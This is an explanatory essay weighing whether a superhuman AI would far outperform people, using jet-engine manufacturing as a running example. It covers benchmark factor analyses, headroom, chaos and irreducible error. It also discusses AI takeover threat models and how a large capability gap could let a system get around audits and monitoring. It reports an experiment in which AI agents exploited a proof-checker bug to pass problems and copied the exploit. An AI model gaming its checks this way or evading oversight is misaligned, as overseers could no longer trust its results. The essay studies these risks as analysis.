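# Would a superhuman AI far outperform people across many domains? The case for and against a large capability gap

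## What the claim says and what it rests on

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a system able to reason better than any person would also far outperform people at practical work as varied as designing machines, planning supply chains and winning wars. Much of the dispute is about how large the advantage would be. A better reasoner would presumably have some edge at most kinds of work, but the arguments usually depend on a large one.

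Suppose a manufacturer puts such a system in charge of making jet engines. Rolls-Royce, for example, builds the Trent XWB, the engine of the Airbus A350, using 16 manufacturing plants, 11 engineering and testing facilities, and 75 partners and suppliers in 16 countries, according to the company's *The Trent XWB*. The first thousand engines of one version each took about 25,000 parts and more than 6,000 assembly steps, the trade site Airframer reported. In a sister engine, the high-pressure turbine blades run 200 °C above their melting point, according to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 durability*. A commercial engine also has to run for tens of thousands of hours before an overhaul, as the writer Brian Potter stresses in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025).

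If an AI better than the best human engineer were in charge of developing engines, the engines might burn less fuel, crack less often, or cost half as much. They might also come out much the same, a little sooner. The result depends on how capable the AI is and on how much of the job is thinking.

### Human-level, superhuman, superintelligent

*Human-level AI*, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also set the bar at the median human in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are but still lack generality. Calling a system "human-level" therefore describes its weaker abilities better than its strongest ones.

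*Superhuman AI* is a system whose general reasoning exceeds that of the best individual humans. This definition leaves open whether the system is also better at particular tasks, such as designing or selling engines. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) uses the word in nearly the same way, for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Older definitions often included superiority across many fields. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Anyone who starts from that definition assumes the breadth that needs to be argued for.

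*Superintelligence*, or ASI, is a more demanding standard, and here means a system that beats large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. The ASI must do this in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would have to outperform 200,000 years of expert work in at most one year.

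The human team is limited to 2010 technology because people with newer tools can do more. In the extreme case, a team with no such limit could "solve" any problem by building an ASI and asking it. The DeepMind report also considers a different definition, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. The report sets this definition aside, partly because it suggests that humans would be obsolete, when people would still have to direct the system toward outputs they find worthwhile.

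Behind these definitions stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent $\pi$ by its performance across all computable tasks:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected performance on task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. The DeepMind report uses the score as loose grounding and does not try to calculate it. The score is a weighted average, which matters here because a system can score far above any human and still be worse than a competent engineer at designing turbine blades. The report acknowledges that capability profiles may be jagged in this way.

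If the system in charge of the engine plant is an ASI in the DeepMind sense, it outperforms Rolls-Royce by definition. The dispute is over superhuman AI, which is better than the best engineer but not obviously better than the company. The gap between the two is large. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist of extraordinary ability. She thinks a somewhat superhuman system might greatly reduce the effort needed for one research project without replacing people across many projects.

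### Faster, more numerous, or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

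At the engine plant, speed would mean finishing a stress analysis in an hour instead of a month. A collective could assign an engineer to each of the 25,000 parts. Quality is harder to picture, almost by definition, but an example might be a way of cooling a blade that no human team would have thought of.

These advantages suit different work. The guide suggests that a person who thinks ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. A collective needs a task that splits into parts, and its members spend effort on communicating. Bostrom calls the tasks that each form handles well its "direct reach". He also argues that all three forms have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the other two. A lot depends on this last claim, because it lets someone argue from speed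 and numbers, which computers plausibly supply, to quality, which is much harder to establish. How long one form would take to bring about the others is a separate question, and it may be the one that matters most for a threat that unfolds over months.

### Capability gap and practical advantage

A *capability gap* is the difference between what an AI and people can achieve on the same task with the same resources. A *practical advantage* is the part of that gap that shows up in cost, speed, quality, output, or victory in a contest. The two are easy to confuse, and the engine industry in 2026 shows why they should be kept separate.

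ST Engineering, a Singapore company, makes nacelles, the outer housings of jet engines. A nacelle takes about six weeks to produce, but by February 2026 waits for components and materials had stretched to as much as a year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Supply chain chaos becomes aviation’s ‘new norm’ as demand hits records* (2026). Even an AI skilled enough to halve the production time would save only three weeks, while the wait for parts could still last a year. Titanium and nickel tubing took 50 to 60 weeks to arrive, up from 20 before the pandemic, because mills had stopped producing for four years and the war in Ukraine had cut off Russian exports, previously about half of the world's titanium supply. A smarter buyer could not always have avoided the delay by ordering early. ST Engineering's Jeffrey Lam told Reuters that some items were so scarce worldwide that customers could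 not buy them in advance.

Better thinking can still help somewhat with a shortage like this (a designer might find a way to use less titanium, for example), and shortages also ease with time. The four largest engine makers raised their combined output by more than 25% in the first half of 2026 over a year earlier, according to CAPA's *Global production of commercial turbofan engines approaching levels last seen during 2018*. But in the short run, a wide capability gap in production engineering could have had very little effect.

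A small gap in capability can also have a large effect. Pratt & Whitney's PW1100G engine has had durability problems, so the company has had to support engines already in service while also delivering new ones. In February 2026, Airbus warned that it might have to park finished aircraft without engines (FlightGlobal, *Airbus unlikely to obtain more Leap engines to offset shortage*, 2026). If an engineer only slightly better than the existing ones could have caught the weakness at the design stage, that small gap would have affected a great many aircraft, though it is unclear whether anyone could have caught it then.

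A small advantage can also matter a lot in a contest, because one side only has to be better than its opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be lethal, rely on this point in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who they say turned relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning into domination, though their brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

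### Four premises

To get from superhuman reasoning to a large practical advantage across many domains, the argument needs roughly the following.

1. General reasoning ability carries over to most domains, so that a system which out-reasons the best people also does better at engine design, logistics or negotiation. A sceptic denies that one ability lifts all the others, and expects an uneven capability profile, far above humans at some tasks and below them at others.
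2. Those domains have headroom, meaning distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. A sceptic replies that in many domains that matter people are already close to the limit, often because of irreducible error, the error that remains however well anyone uses the available information.
3. Copying and speed multiply the advantage, because one system can run as a great many copies, each faster than a person. The denial here is that much work does not divide, so that extra copies soon add little.
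4. The cognitive advantage becomes practical results. A sceptic holds that results depend on materials, experiments, money and permission as well as on thought, and that people with AI tools would share much of the benefit.

Supporters of the claim emphasise different premises. Yudkowsky and Soares stress speed and copying, and add that the quality of an AI's thinking could also improve. Bostrom (2009) came close to stating the fourth premise on its own in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If that is right, more brain power should speed up nearly everything.

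Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the list in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They deny that intelligence sits on a single measurable scale, and they think humans are near the limit in some of the areas that people worry about most. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it. Grace is a less committed critic. She treats headroom as an open question but guesses that there is a lot of it. She attributes human power mostly to shared knowledge and coordination rather than individual intellect, but guesses that AI systems would be better than people at both. She objects that the argument has gaps, some of which may well be fillable.

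Some of the premises are more necessary than others. If a system's thinking were good enough, a single copy might be sufficient, and the third premise would help but not be needed. Enough fast copies could also make up for each one being only modestly superior. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher on any of them, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. The fourth premise seems to have no substitute, because without it the engines would still arrive late even if the other three were true.

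Each of the four could be true in some domains and false in others. For example, all four might hold for software while two fail for medicine. Whether a superhuman AI would far outperform people would then depend on the domain.

### Why the size of the gap matters for risk

A threat model is an account of how some harm would come about. In the one Grace reconstructs, people build superhuman AI systems with bad goals, and the systems then take control of the future. They might do this quickly, through extraordinary weapons or strategy, or gradually, by accumulating money and influence faster than people do. The fast version needs an enormous capability gap, because the systems have to overcome the combined efforts of everyone else. The gradual version can work with a smaller gap, provided the gap lasts and nothing offsets it.

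AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, notes in its outline of the argument that there are many forms of power, and that it is unclear whether an advantage in competence would ultimately outweigh all the others. These other forms include allies and legal rights, and an AI might start with neither. Grace argues that if the capability gap is small, there is less pressure for power to shift toward AI systems, and any loss of human control is slower and easier to counter, for instance by subsidising human involvement in the economy.

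Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that control becomes a much more tractable problem if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. They propose familiar engineering methods: audits before deployment, monitoring during it, fail-safes, and "least privilege", the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. Most of these methods work best when overseers can roughly follow what the system is doing and the system cannot easily get around the controls. Both conditions are likely to hold if the capability gap is small. If the gap is large, an auditor might approve a plan without seeing what it was for, and a rival firm or army competing with the system might lose.

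An AI with uneven abilities could still be dangerous, depending largely on where it is strongest, so unevenness alone would not prove the optimists right. A system that was mediocre at jet engines, for example, could be dangerous if it were far better than people at breaking into computers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority in only one or two areas may be enough for a decisive advantage.

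The total amount of AI thinking matters too. Grace thinks that AI systems that are together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, and that systems together as capable as a million present-day human civilisations probably could. The range between these is enormous, and the four premises bear on where a superhuman AI would fall in it.

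## Whether being better at reasoning makes an AI better at everything

The first premise is that a better general reasoner is also better at engine design, logistics or negotiation. Psychologists have long observed something similar in people, who tend to do well on one kind of mental test if they do well on others. AI systems' test scores show a similar pattern, but this is weaker evidence for the premise than it first appears.

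### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even quite different ones. He proposed a single underlying ability, *g* or general intelligence, to explain this. The pattern has since turned up in many populations and with many sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores, and that the *g* calculated from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with the *g* from another. General intelligence also strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

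"Accounts for" has a fairly simple meaning here. Suppose there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then has this share of the total:

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With ten tests and an average correlation of 0.4, the share is 46%, which is within the human range. So the share is mostly another way of expressing the average correlation, and it doesn't explain why the tests correlate.

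Psychologists disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. Others think abilities help each other develop. Krakauer separates "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", the supposed single cause, and a person can accept the first while denying the second.

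If a single cause lay behind performance on all the tests, an AI developer who improved it would improve everything at once. But if the tests merely draw on overlapping abilities, a developer could greatly improve mathematical reasoning with little effect on negotiation. People also share nearly the same brain design and grow up among other people, so correlations between their test scores need not hold for a machine that learned in some other way.

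### A general factor in AI test scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models take every test. Epoch therefore borrows item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach. In its basic form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

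$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The index can compare two models that share no tests, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

The formula gives each model only one capability, so it would produce a single number even if the models had several distinct abilities. The evidence for a general factor is how well the formula fits. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that predicted scores match actual ones very well, and it names what was left over "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 between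 benchmarks from the same category.

Other researchers have applied the psychologists' methods to AI models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, and Krakauer compiled scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

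| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first factor | After removing the release-date trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 59.6% of shared variance, down from 74.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | not given |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | not given |

All four shares exceed the usual human figure. The last column matters because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and Epoch AI cautions that this raises the correlations when a dataset covers a long period. Zhu and Krakauer each subtracted the trend across release dates, and a general factor remained. Zhu's estimate is too imprecise to be sure that the factor's share fell (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5). Zhu also points out that subtracting the trend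 removes some real progress.

Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study imitate paid professional tasks or jobs that take many steps with software tools. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. The average of a model's other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variance on these four, and a three-factor description predicted 81%. A model that does well on academic questions therefore usually does well on simulated office work too. However, the other eleven scores included the remaining three work benchmarks, which made the prediction easier, and these benchmarks only simulate real work.

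Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The second group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. After removing the general factor, he found that what remained was mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as underlying specialisation. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, subtracting it forces the average to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The more informative result is that, relative to their overall level, models good at competition mathematics also tended to be good at graduate science questions, while those good at school arithmetic tended to be good at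 writing code.

It is no clearer why AI scores rise together than why people's scores do. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers train them with the benchmarks in mind. If companies work on every skill the benchmarks test, all the scores will improve, whether or not one skill helps another.

### An uneven profile

These correlations come from comparing AI models with one another, so they don't by themselves establish the premise, which compares AI with people. Imagine ten models whose mathematics scores run from 50 to 95 and whose engine-design scores run from 1 to 10, with the models in the same order on both tests. The correlation could be perfect, and a single factor could account for all the variation in scores. But if a good human engineer scored 60 on each test, the best model would be far better than the engineer at mathematics and far worse at engine design.

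Models in 2026 have somewhat uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind list recent AI achievements, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. The researchers write in the same report that current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, and that continual learning and reliable reasoning remain large open problems.

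Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, contrasts models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam with models that consistently lose at noughts and crosses. He adds that even superb coding agents are not yet good enough for a company to hire one outright as a software engineer.

The unevenness is hard to measure. A model that scores 95% on a mathematics test and 60% on a test of operating a computer is not necessarily better at mathematics, because the second test may be harder. A fair comparison requires people to take both tests, or two graders to judge the same work. Reed cites a result of the second kind from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix faults in real software projects. Human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the benchmark's automatic graders accepted. The maintainers presumably cared about more than the graders could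 check, so even a near-perfect score on such a test would overstate how good the model was at the job.

### Training where answers can be checked

A common explanation for the uneven profile is that current training methods work best where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A program can check a numerical answer to a maths problem, or run code against tests, in seconds and at almost no cost. No comparable program exists for scoring a negotiation or a ten-year engine programme.

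Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic theory around a similar distinction in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the boundary of automation to fall between work that someone can measure and work that nobody can, replacing the older boundary between routine and non-routine work. On this view, a task can be prestigious and very complex and still be easy to automate. They note that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, whose quality a person can judge in seconds. They do not think the boundary is fixed, because AI keeps turning things that nobody measured into data.

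Reed emphasises practice instead. A model can practise only where it has problems to work on, and he thinks the current supply is artificial and expensive. He says that at Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, one engineer spends about a week on a task that corrects a single observed failure in a leading model. If skill at one thing readily spread to others, developers would presumably not need to buy such narrow tasks.

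Reed's second point is that the internet contains the work itself for software, but descriptions and advice for most other jobs. He suggests that training a model on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the card game Dominion, where Claude can write persuasively about strategy but is not very good at choosing one that wins. By the same reasoning, a model could have read every published book about jet engines and still lack most of what an engine maker learns from its own failed tests.

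The general factor is consistent with this explanation, because scores will rise together if developers train models in whatever skills the benchmarks cover. A better test would measure how much a model improves at a task that no developer had trained it for and no benchmark resembled. The factor analyses do not provide this test, because they include only benchmarks that developers could see.

### The Goodhart Singularity

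Some AI developers hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers develop all the other abilities. If reasoning carried over easily to other fields, this might work quickly, even inside a closed data centre. Reed thinks it would not. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He predicts that an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would appear to approach superintelligence, but its gains would not carry over outside the laboratory.

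Reed answers three objections. The first is that better algorithms would need less data. He replies that usable data do not exist for most tasks, so needing a thousand times less would not help. The second is that the AI could simulate the world and practise there. Reed replies that a system that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation is right, and that some information does not exist until people act. For example, many customers do not know what they will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

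The last objection is that a superhuman AI could know little about negotiation or war when it leaves the data centre, but learn them very quickly. Reed doubts that automated researchers could design an AI that learns this way, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

This last reply seems the weakest. A laboratory already has many varied problems, including unfamiliar games, mathematics, code, and old scientific data whose results it can hide from the system. If a method learned all of these from a few examples, it would be hard to rule out that it could learn engine design the same way. Similarly, a new engineer starts with no experience of the firm's engines and becomes useful long before seeing millions of examples. Reed's argument is stronger against an AI that must already be good at everything when it leaves the data centre.

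His conclusion is also about timing. He does not rule out superintelligence, and he expects the missing data to arrive as companies put AI systems to work across the economy, or as AI companies build businesses of their own. AI companies already get this data for coding, because they use their own coding tools and see the results. If he is right, a superhuman AI's abilities would spread to new domains about as fast as it got access to real work in them.

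### The evaluation problem and the abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe two related obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence. They call the first the evaluation problem. AI systems need a signal of whether they are improving, and a system that optimises hard against an imperfect test tends to find its flaws. In one experiment they describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others soon copied it, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Even in mathematics, then, evaluation is only as reliable as the checker. Above the human level, evaluation gets harder because people can no longer supply better answers for comparison.

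The report suggests two possible solutions. Developers could generate tests automatically, for example by having AI systems set problems for one another or compete directly. They could also use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which a system can hardly achieve by exploiting a bug in a test. But success at such goals is rare and slow to appear, so it gives a weak training signal. The DeepMind researchers regard the problem as unsolved.

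Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, hypothesizes that AI models face an "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. The report illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the barrier is real, a model might be superhuman only in speed and memory.

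The report's reply is that large groups of AI systems could still go far beyond what a single system can do, and that a different kind of training, with more direct interaction with the world, might remove the barrier. The example also has a problem, because a brilliant person in 1600 would not have arrived at general relativity either. By the report's own account, human concepts took the efforts of a whole society over millennia. The barrier may therefore be a good reason to doubt that one AI could replace civilisation, but a superhuman AI only has to reason better than the best individual people, and few of them invent a concept as important as force. Existing concepts are probably enough for most engineering.

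### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A more radical objection is that "better at reasoning in general" has no meaning. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in 2017 that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. His 2026 claim that intelligence has an upper bound is a separate argument about how much room there is for improvement.

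A string of coin flips illustrates the theorem. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, however regular the earlier results were. Every method of prediction is therefore right half the time on average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017); MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. His main point was that the real world is not like that. It has regularities, and some methods can find more kinds of regularity than others. The least general method in his example always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip this probability of heads:

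$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the probability of heads at about two thirds. Given a few hundred flips, it does nearly as well as the first method on the 73% coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it misses patterns in the order of the flips. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third probability of heads, while a person soon predicts each flip almost perfectly. In this sense, the person is more general than the rule, and something else could in principle be more general still.

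This seems a sufficient answer to the theorem. It shows that generality comes in degrees and that a highly general mind is possible. It doesn't show whether any particular AI is that general, or how much experience it would need in a new domain. Yudkowsky accepts that some experience is necessary, but argues that concluding a lot is necessary takes further evidence, and that an AI might acquire what it needs in three days rather than three decades. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a vastly superhuman level in three days, without studying human games. Go is a favourable case, however, because its rules determine the winner, so the program could judge the result of every game perfectly and practise without limit.

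*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) parodies several such objections by giving seven reasons why no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size also has more than one dimension, and people can dispute which one counts, yet a lorry is plainly larger than a person. The comparison works when a machine is ahead in every dimension that matters. AI systems in 2026 are in some ways more like a ladder, which is taller than most people but much lighter, because they are ahead of people in some dimensions and behind in others.

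In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They also concede that more computing power may not always produce a smarter AI and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. This comparison shows that a very wide gap does not require a single scale. It is weaker evidence that better individual reasoning would produce such a gap, because much of the human lead comes from knowledge that people accumulated and shared, as Grace argues.

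### Versions of the premise that survive

There is little support for the strongest version of the claim, that any system that reasons better than the best people will outperform them in every domain. The benchmark correlations do not compare AI with people, and today's models are very good at some things and poor at others. These models are not a decisive counterexample, because they are not yet superhuman in general reasoning. A defender could say that their weak spots show what they still lack. But if a system counts as a superhuman reasoner only once it has no weak spots, the claim becomes true by definition, and the open question is whether anyone will build such a system.

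With the same information and the same chance to practise, a better reasoner will probably do better in most domains. Human test scores support this, and so, less clearly, does a single index's success in predicting how well AI models do on simulated professional work. This more modest claim doesn't specify how large the advantage would be.

It also depends on practice, and AI systems will get more of that in some fields than in others. A superhuman AI would probably far outperform people first in mathematics, software and other work that a machine can check, including some dangerous work, such as breaking into computers. At the engine plant, it might soon write better simulation software than any human team, but need years of access to test results before it was better than people at predicting which blades will crack.

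A large capability gap could also arise without general ability. Developers could train AI systems in one domain after another until few were left, and a system with a thousand separately trained skills would threaten its competitors as much as one with a single deep ability. This would be slow if each failure took a week of an engineer's time. It would be much faster if AI systems could write the training tasks themselves, provided that someone or something could tell whether the tasks were any good.

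## How much room there is above the best human performance

However well an AI reasons and however much it practises, it can outperform people only at tasks where it is possible to do better than the best human. This is not possible in noughts and crosses, because two people who know the game always draw. A superhuman AI could do no better than draw against either of them, and a careful ten-year-old can already do that.

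Chess has plenty. Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 in 2014, the highest of any human player, and computer rating lists put the best programs several hundred points above that. On the Elo scale, which chess uses, a player whose rating is $D$ points below an opponent's can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

A chess player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the available points. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so their ratings are only roughly comparable with people's. Noughts and crosses, like chess, involves no luck or hidden information, but people can work through every line of play in it. Chess has far too many lines for that.

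A task can also leave little room above the best human performance because it is too hard for any mind to do well. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited thinking power, bound only by the laws of physics, would do some tasks badly. A superhuman AI would be far weaker than that mind, so the same limits would apply to it. They also think that many other tasks leave ample room to outperform people.

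### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could predict the entire future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson reply that many systems are chaotic, so small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate.

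Suppose, purely for illustration, that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the initial measurements have error $\varepsilon_0$ and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $E$, it lasts this many days:

$$t = 2\log_2\frac{E}{\varepsilon_0}$$

Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about twenty days, the time it takes the error to double ten times. Another thousandfold improvement would add another twenty days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about $10^{55}$ times more precise.

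Measurements cannot improve that much. Shrinking the initial error from a kilometre to the width of an atom would extend the forecast by about 86 days, and quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty unavoidable at that scale. Better reasoning can improve the equations and make fuller use of the data, but any small remaining mistake in the equations grows in the same way as a measurement error.

Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can forecast rain in Derby on a particular day next year, but anyone with old records can estimate how many wet days the year will have. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistics. But in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably, and others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start.

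People may be partly chaotic too. Individual neurons sometimes behave chaotically, though it is unclear how much this affects the whole brain. If chaos makes some human behavior inherently unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

### Irreducible error

Chaos is one source of irreducible error. Suppose that someone has to predict a quantity $Y$ from information $X$, and that the cost of a mistake is the square of its size. For any method of prediction $f$, the average cost has two parts:

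$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(f(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

The first part of the error is irreducible because it comes from cases that look identical on the available information but turn out differently. The second part measures how far a method falls short of the best use of that information, and it is the only part a better reasoner can reduce. If the best people have already brought it close to zero, a better reasoner has almost no room to improve on them.

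Suppose that 10% of the turbine blades at the engine plant crack before their first overhaul, and that an engineer knows nothing else about them. The best forecast is a 10% chance for every blade. If a crack counts as 1 and no crack as 0, the average squared error is 0.09, and greater intelligence could not reduce it. Now suppose a scan finds a flaw in one blade in ten, and that 82% of the flawed blades crack but only 2% of the others. With the scan results, the best possible error for the same blades falls to about 0.03.

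So a claim that people are near the limit is incomplete unless it specifies what information is available. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in a 2026 post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, attribute irreducible error to the randomness of the phenomenon itself. They think this error leaves little room to outperform trained people in many areas, such as forecasting elections. They may be right about elections, but some of what looks like randomness comes from missing information. An AI that only reasoned better from the old blade records would still face the error of 0.09. If it thought of the scan, it could reduce that minimum error, though someone would still have to build the scanner and test enough blades.

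Better theory can also make a field more predictable. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the example of weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory. Forecasters before then could easily have concluded that they were near the limit of how well weather could be predicted.

We can't tell from poor human performance alone how much of the error an AI could avoid. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experts tend to do badly, which includes parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. These experts may do badly because their subject is unpredictable, or because they seldom find out whether they were right and so never learn. An AI with good records of past outcomes might do much better than they do if the problem is a lack of feedback, but no better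 if the subject is unpredictable.

A noisy task can still reward skill if it comes up often enough. Sotala reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein count poker and warfare among such tasks. Suppose a poker player's average gain per hand is a twentieth of the typical swing (one standard deviation). After 100 hands the player has about a 69% chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 hands the player is almost certain to be. A trading firm could exploit a similar edge over many trades, but a general usually fights too few battles for luck to average out.

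### Chollet's optimum

In 2017, François Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue against general intelligence. In March 2026 posts that Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Chollet instead describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound". Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* explains this ratio as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical.

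Chollet says that smart individuals have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

Chollet is right that a conversion ratio can have an optimum. Towell identifies it as Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real computer could carry it out in full. But the optimum could be far above human performance, so Chollet needs evidence of how close people are to it.

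Towell supports Chollet with results from ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test reasoning from a few examples. Towell puts people at about 85% and AI systems well below them. This comparison is out of date for the first version of the test, on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. The o3 result doesn't refute Chollet, because the model had far more training than any person gets. Neither the human score nor the AI score measures the distance to the optimum, since people and AI systems could both be far below it.

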